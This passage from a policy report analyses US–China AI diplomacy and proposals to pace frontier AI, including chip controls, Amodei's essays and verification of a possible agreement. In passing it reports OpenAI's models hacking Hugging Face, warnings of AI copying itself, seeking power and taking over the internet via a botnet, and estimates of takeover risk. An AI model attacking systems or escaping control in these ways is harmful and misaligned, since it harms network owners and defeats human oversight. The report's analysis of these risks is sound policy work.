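Trump meanwhile publicly opposed new controls. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A few hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said that AI development should be "always under human control". On 2 October, a week after the agreement, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down such cooperation while announcing a voluntary accord with six American technology companies.

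Trump's refusal to accept joint rules did not end the dialogue, and Washington was still ready to compare safety methods with China. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command.

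### What did the leaders agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that the two countries needed "joint guardrails", and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to set up "minimum guardrails". Trump also said they had discussed superintelligence, but he did not explain the term. In his government's usage, it could mean any AI.

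Bessent gave more detail the next day, in an interview reported by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement in two ways: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The difference matters for systems such as a ship's automatic defences, which may have to pick out and shoot down a missile within seconds. The first version could forbid this, while the second probably would not.

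Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that neither version appeared in any written statement released after the talks. According to the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Xi had used the same words in September. Udinmwen noted for TechRadar in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. For now the understanding is weaker than the Lima statement, which both governments put in writing.

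It is also unclear whether the dialogue met a second time in November. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the talks as still to come. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen summit, as reported by AsiaOne, covers the presidents' conversation but mentions no separate session. The two leaders expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

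The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but Berkowitz found no indication of how serious an incident would have to be to warrant using it, and EconoTimes could find no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after a warning. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The two governments have published nothing that indicates whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing if the models had hacked a company in Shanghai instead.

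In one unplanned case, Chinese technology helped with American safety. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the attempt, so the team used an open Chinese model instead.

### How seriously does China take the risks?

Chinese institutions have written about extreme risks from AI for some time. In September 2024 a national standards committee published a safety framework warning that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of safety commitments through an industry alliance. In February 2025 several leading universities and laboratories formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself abroad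 as the counterpart of the British and American testing institutes. But it is a coalition of existing bodies and has no power over the companies that build frontier models.

In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an article warning that AI could threaten human survival. Observers disagree about how far this represents the leadership's view. The Party's Central Committee publishes Qiushi, so its editors would hardly print a warning the leadership found unacceptable. But the journal also runs signed essays by officials and scholars, which don't bind the government as a State Council plan does. The article is good evidence that people inside the Party can now make this argument openly, but weaker evidence that Beijing would give anything up because of it.

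*What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing has dismissed some of the same warnings as "fearmongering" when they come from Americans, and that it regards calls to slow AI down as an attempt to hold China back. A country four to nine months behind could, without contradiction, believe that advanced AI is dangerous and suspect that the leader wants a pause to stay ahead.

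Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk American companies were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up.

China's proposals for the rest of the world focus more on access to AI than on limits. At Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. No major Western democracy signed. According to Roytburg, China presents the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate it. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", a remark aimed at American chip controls.

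*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the consultations before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought together all 193 member states in Geneva in July. In the consultations, governments put building countries' own AI capacity first, while most other groups that took part put safety first. China is offering help with AI capacity, which many governments say they want. The United States has been assembling its own group around supply chains for chips and minerals. Neither country's group is a natural place for the two leading AI powers to discuss how to keep control of their models.

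### Did fear of losing the race keep them apart?

Security concerns have blocked several kinds of contact that might have made AI safer. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which shares methods for testing models, started in November 2024 without China. The following month the two governments renewed a 1979 agreement on scientific cooperation, but limited it to basic research and excluded critical technologies such as AI.

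Access to Mythos is a harder case. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, in which about 150 organisations in 15 countries strengthen their systems against attacks Mythos makes possible. No Chinese institution takes part, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request to use the model. In June the US government restricted foreign access to both Mythos and Fable 5, a version with safeguards against misuse. It later lifted the controls on Fable 5, but in mid-July it still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. Chinese hospitals and power stations would be safer if someone found their security flaws before attackers did. But attackers could use the same model, so Washington would have had reason to hesitate over sharing it even without the rivalry.

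Distrust has also affected what the two sides think the talks are for. Asia Times reported that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They also expected more American controls whatever happened. People who believe this will treat an American proposal to share test results as an attempt to collect information about Chinese models.

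In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials recommend safety talks because these would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China could benefit in the same way. This security argument for contact is especially relevant to the fear of a secret programme, because officials who meet their counterparts regularly can learn who works on what. Dialogue can't rule out a secret programme, but a government would learn even less without it.

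Trump has given the clearest evidence that the race gets in the way of joint rules. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, the same reason he gave when he called off the signing of his testing order in May. But he also opposes international control of AI in general, and might well have refused common rules even if an ally such as France had proposed them.

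The two governments have held talks despite hostile measures around the same time. The Geneva meeting came seven months after Washington tightened its chip controls. The New York meeting took place in the same month that American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. The presidents met anyway, and Bessent said that competition had no bearing on their understanding about military AI.

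The talks survived partly because they covered more than AI. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, diplomats ran the first dialogue, but trade negotiators now handle AI because they meet often and their channel is fairly stable. One drawback is that the talks will probably focus more on trade and export controls, according to the same analysis, while MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of them entirely. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. If the same people negotiate trade and AI safety, Beijing may ask for chips in return for cooperation on safety, and a collapse of the trade truce could end talks on both.

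Fear of AI itself probably brought the two sides together in 2026. Trump had planned his trip to Beijing well before April, so Mythos doesn't explain why the presidents met, but it helps explain why they discussed AI. Mythos showed that a model could find flaws in software that both countries use, and neither government wants criminals to have such a tool. China's minister of state security later named Mythos when he warned of a leap in hacking ability.

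Anthropic has argued that safety talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. The Mythos episode gives this some support, since an American advance seems to have made Beijing more interested in talking. Xu's remark counts against this, because if developers take a danger seriously only after their own models display it, keeping China well behind could delay its engineers in becoming worried enough to accept limits. Two episodes can't settle the question, but they suggest that a visible demonstration of danger may matter more than the size of the lead.

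### What can rivals discuss without giving away secrets?

During the Cold War, the United States publicly described the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would install similar ones. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had locks too, and the idea of a lock did not help anyone build a better bomb. Some subjects in AI are similar. The topics in this table come mainly from a short list by MacCarthy and Schonander, plus the incident channel and the Shenzhen understanding. The last column gives the details that a cautious government would probably withhold.

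| Topic | What each side could share | What it would probably keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | A warning that a model has attacked a foreign network or escaped its developer's control | The flaw the model used, until somebody has repaired it |
| Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | How testers measure whether a model would help someone to build one | The dangerous questions and answers |
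| Hacking | General methods for testing a model's abilities and limiting misuse | Unrepaired flaws, and how well its best unreleased model performs |
| Reliability | Examples of faulty code or advice that could damage a power grid | Weaknesses in its own grid |
| Keeping control of AI agents | Ways to confine a model and monitor what it does | Training methods that also make the model more capable |
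| Military use | Which decisions a person must take | How its weapons choose targets |

In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing and agreed on a list of things that AI systems should never do, including copying or improving themselves without human approval. Officials and private experts also meet in semi-official "Track 1.5" dialogues, where they can speak more freely and explore subjects that governments aren't ready to negotiate, though they can't commit their governments. One such dialogue in Beijing in August 2026 had AI on its agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

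Open-weight models are a good subject for technical work because China publishes so many of them and nobody knows how to keep their safeguards in place. MacCarthy and Schonander would welcome joint research on this, but they warn against pressing China to stop publishing its models. Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to make its companies less competitive, and Trump's AI plan encourages American companies to publish open models too.

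Even on easy subjects, cooperation needs people to carry it out. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the two governments need agencies that can test models, set thresholds and follow up on what they learn. Without these, an endorsement by two presidents produces "a channel rather than a process". The incident channel fits this description so far.

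MacCarthy and Schonander recommend what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action. Each government explains how it handles a risk, and each adopts what it finds useful for its own reasons, without asking for anything in return. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, thinks the talks should go further and aim for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, American capabilities.

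Parallel action suits measures that a country would want whatever its rival did. The United States is better off keeping people in charge of its nuclear weapons even if China doesn't, and a Chinese laboratory benefits from confining its own models properly. Parallel action doesn't suit a slowdown, because a country that fears losing will slow down only if it expects its rival to do the same. Almost all the cooperation since 2024 has consisted of parallel measures, which require very little trust. A mutual slowdown would need real concessions from both sides and some way of checking that each had made them.

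## What forms could US-led coordination take, and would they hold if a rival cheated?

Proposals for US-led coordination differ mainly in whose AI development they would slow. A closed national project would slow no one, while a coalition of democracies would try to slow China. American companies could slow themselves while they are still ahead, and a US–China agreement would slow both countries. Only the agreement relies on a promise from China, but a secret Chinese programme could undermine any of the four.

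| | Closed national project | Coalition of democracies | American companies pace themselves | US–China agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part? | Washington and the companies it picks | The United States and its allies | American developers | Both governments and their developers |
| What does it limit? | Who sees the work | China's access to chips and models | How fast American AI improves | How fast both countries' AI improves |
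| Who checks? | The US government, mostly in secret | Export control officials | Evaluators inside the companies | Inspectors or devices that both sides trust |
| What if China has a secret programme? | The two projects race, and theft may help China | The programme has fewer chips | The United States may slow down more than it can afford | China gains unless somebody finds the programme in time |
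| What is lost if it has none? | Time for safety, and perhaps the chance to avoid a race | Chip sales and goodwill | A few months of progress | Possibly years of progress, and the cost of inspections |

### A closed national project

The Manhattan Project-style effort that the US-China Commission proposed in 2024 is the best-known design of this kind. It would help against a secret Chinese programme only if it kept its results from Chinese spies. If there were no such programme, it would have given up time that could have gone to safety in order to beat a rival that didn't exist.

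The US government can prepare for an AI emergency without starting a race. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that it build a prototype data centre secure enough to resist hackers working for foreign states. The facility would be useful whether or not China has a secret AI programme, because a company that trained a model too dangerous to leave on commercial servers could move it there. RAND estimates the cost at $37 million to $50 million for a proof of concept and up to $345 million for a larger version, less than 4% of the cost of Google's Omaha site.

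### A coalition that keeps the lead

Amodei's entente is the main example of a coalition. Anthropic argues that democracies already have the advantage because they lead in compute, and that they mostly need to avoid squandering it.

IFP estimates that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power, but only about a tenfold advantage in the computing power each country can use. It attributes the difference to approved chip sales, smuggling, foundries that may be supplying Chinese front companies, and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. The White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

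IFP estimates that tighter chip controls could raise the usable advantage to well over 100-fold and add several months to an American lead of about eight months. Stopping distillation could add another seven months, according to an American industry estimate. In the best case the lead might exceed two years, but chip controls and other measures would then have to add at least nine months to the 15 from the existing lead and stopping distillation, which is a lot to expect.

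This is the best design for dealing with a secret programme, because chip controls work even if nobody finds it. The programme could still use Huawei's chips, though. If no such programme exists, the United States loses chip sales and some of its chance of better relations with Beijing.

Critics think the damage to relations would be serious. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, argues that Amodei's hostility to China makes an arms race more likely. This is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Advocates can rightly answer that China is already trying hard to catch up, but it might try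 harder, or take more risks, if it expected the coalition to keep it behind for good.

Countries outside the rivalry have their own complaints. The Cairo Review published an argument that Washington's aggressive approach to China is upending progress towards a global framework for AI safety, and Pakistan made a related complaint at the Security Council. Even allies have reason to be wary, because after Washington's limits on Mythos 5, a country that helped enforce the chip controls could not be sure of getting the best models in return.

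Defenders of American leadership can reply that most frontier AI companies are American, so Washington is best placed to regulate them. This is a good argument for American rules on American companies, but it gives the Netherlands or South Korea much less reason to give up sales to China. That is why Amodei's plan includes sharing AI's benefits with countries that join.

### Building AGI together

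Some researchers would give other countries votes as well as access. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed that one international laboratory build advanced AI while member states banned such work everywhere else. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) suggested a looser arrangement based on Intelsat, a satellite consortium that the United States founded with a group of allies in 1964. Votes in Intelsat depended on investment, so the United States began with about 61% of them, and its share fell as more countries joined.

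A project like Intelsat that left China out would face a secret Chinese programme much as the coalition would, but it would have more staff, from more countries, who could leak its methods. A world laboratory that included China would teach Chinese scientists things they could use in a secret copy, but China would have less reason to build one if it already owned part of the original. If nobody cheated, the main loss would be competition, because there would be no other laboratory to expose the project's mistakes.

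The United States made an offer of this kind in 1946. The Baruch Plan would have put atomic energy under the control of an international authority, and the United States would have given up its bombs once inspections were working. The Soviet Union, which was secretly building a bomb, wanted the United States to disarm first, and the plan failed.

### American companies slow themselves down

On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warned that AI companies could be close to automating their own research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort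 to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In an early count, 546 signatories were from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or roughly 10%, 3% and 2% of those companies' staff. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, but Elon Musk's company did not.

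Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the statement was "softpedaling" and should have asked for the option to stop. The more common objection is that China would not wait. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported that some experts favour a deal like those on nuclear arms, with verification and limits on both sides. Jason Wolfe, a signatory from OpenAI, called for verifiable international coordination and wanted to start building the capacity for it now, even if nobody ever used it. So the statement does not depend on trusting China to wait, but it gives no reason to think that Beijing would agree to verification.

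In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for an actual slowdown. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
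2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of this would need government help because it is legally difficult, and competitors who agree to slow down together could fall foul of antitrust law.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

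The White House chose something much milder. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they do not hack other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee should oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

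The accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody enforces it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei considered it only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility". Better auditing could catch a dangerous model, but none of the four layers limits how fast companies advance.

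In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for a law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under this law, the government could block a release, or even training inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. For the speed limit, Amodei suggested companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait, and it delayed one large training run by six weeks.

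Amodei still opposes a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a big enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking tools.

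### Can companies police themselves?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political commentator Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf points out that the government requires those supervisors to be there and that banks face heavy fines. He also argues that an evaluator paid a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk will eventually apply for an engineering job. He instead compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

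Amodei's November proposals would address part of this problem. Evaluators would have legal backing, officials could block a model, and companies would remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. But a law would not by itself close the gap in pay or create enough independent experts. Congress has not passed one, so for now the public depends on companies to keep voluntary promises that cost them money.

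The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes rules that are easier to check than a company's judgement of its own risks. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers. Another rule would reserve 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The publication requirement discourages cheating because a company that disguised capabilities work as safety research would have to share that work with its competitors. A third rule would let companies use only AI that is at least nine months old in their research. Auditors inside the companies would enforce these rules, so none of them needs China's consent.

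### How many months does the American lead buy?

Suppose the United States leads by *G* months. Let *r* be its speed after slowing down and *c* be China's speed, both as fractions of today's pace. China draws level after

T = G / (c − r)

If China keeps its present pace, *c* is 1, and the United States can delay its own progress by at most the length of its lead before China catches up. With an eight-month lead, it could stop for eight months or work at half speed for 16. Either way, its progress would be delayed by eight months.

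Slowing American AI could achieve more if it also slowed China's. An essay called *America First* suggests that Chinese companies may rely so heavily on copying American models that a US slowdown would slow progress everywhere, with no treaty needed. Its author calls this speculation. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. On those estimates, China would take a year to make four to eight months of progress without new American work to copy, which is between a third and two-thirds of its present speed.

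The table shows how long the United States could stop altogether before China drew level.

| Estimated lead today | China keeps its pace | China keeps its pace, and the United States holds three months in reserve | China slows to two-thirds, no reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 1 month | 6 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 5 months | 12 months |
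| 9 months | 9 months | 6 months | 13.5 months |

Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The present lead provides an extra year only if it is at the long end of the estimates and China depends heavily on American work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any estimate of the lead. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, once supposed that careful domestic pacing would cut the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to 40%. These numbers are only an example, but they suggest that people who favour this policy expect it to leave a large risk.

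Amodei's own measures would use up less of the lead. Lifland's group estimated that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if it stayed in force throughout that period. The six-week delay to one training run would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. Even if the United States led by only four months, most of these delays would leave it ahead, so the claim in Leavy's (2026) title, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, is hard to defend.

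Even if the United States lost its lead in models, it would still have an advantage in compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times China's AI compute, and that a leading American company has about three and a half times as much as its Chinese counterpart. With equally capable models, this would let the American company do research about 1.9 times as fast. It could instead match its rival's speed with about 29% of its compute and use the rest for safety, security or customers. Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow companies much overall, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

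Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute when the United States could not. If the nine-to-one figure is right, a Chinese project that used every AI chip in the country would have only as much compute as an American company with a ninth of the US total. It would be formidable, but it would leave no chips for Chinese customers and would be impossible to hide.

A smaller secret laboratory is a different problem, because the United States can measure its lead only over the models it knows about. If a secret laboratory were three months ahead of DeepSeek and Moonshot, the true lead would be three months shorter than measured, which would use up the reserve in the table's third column. A four-month lead leaves little room for such a mistake, but an eight-month lead would still allow five months. If there is no secret laboratory, the United States loses a few months of progress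 and its benefits.

### An agreement with China

The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing AI development in the US would gain at most about a year if China does not follow, whereas an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades.

IFP recommends preparing for a deal without committing to one. Its recommendation on China, one of 23, is that Washington use the existing dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways of verifying them. Meanwhile, the government and industry would develop the verification technology, test it on real hardware and build a data centre whose use outsiders could fully verify. Intelligence agencies would work on monitoring foreign computing without the owner's cooperation, which matters most if China is hiding something. IFP defines pacing as companies shifting resources from automated research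 to safety work or to spreading existing AI if that research crosses a dangerous threshold. That should be easier to negotiate than a general slowdown, because governments can agree on what would count as dangerous even if they disagree about the danger today.

Beijing would also need a reason to sign. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. It proposes that the United States use the threat of throttling to bring about a mutual deal. The threat might work, but Beijing already suspects that American talk of safety is a way to hold it back. Lifland would instead have the United States pause first to show that it was serious, negotiate hard, and resume as slowly as it safely could if China insisted on racing. Pausing would be more convincing than a statement of intent, but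 the United States would lose some of its lead before China had promised anything.

An agreement should survive cheating if inspectors can find a secret programme before it catches up, and the same formula gives a rough test. Suppose a hidden laboratory starts eight months behind and works at half of China's present pace, because it has few chips and must avoid attention. If the United States has stopped completely, the laboratory catches up in 16 months. If the United States is still moving at a quarter of its present pace, that takes 32 months. Parshall's target of two years for finding a hidden project would be too late in the first case but soon enough in the second, so a slowdown is easier to protect than a complete stop.

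If cheating were discovered, the United States could return to full speed with many more chips than its rival, which should deter some cheating. But discovery would not restore safety by itself. The AI Futures Project warns that chips kept away from research during an agreement become "dry tinder" if it collapses. If both countries had limited research to 5% of their compute, each could increase its research compute twentyfold almost overnight, when the two governments trusted each other least. Parrack's figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so work would go about four and a half times faster.

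If China has no secret programme and keeps its word, the main drawback of an agreement is delay. Patients would wait longer for any cures that more advanced AI would have found, and companies would have to admit inspectors while protecting trade secrets from them. IFP would reduce the delay by steering the freed computing power towards uses of existing AI, such as drug discovery, so that a limit on building more capable models need not hold back everything else.
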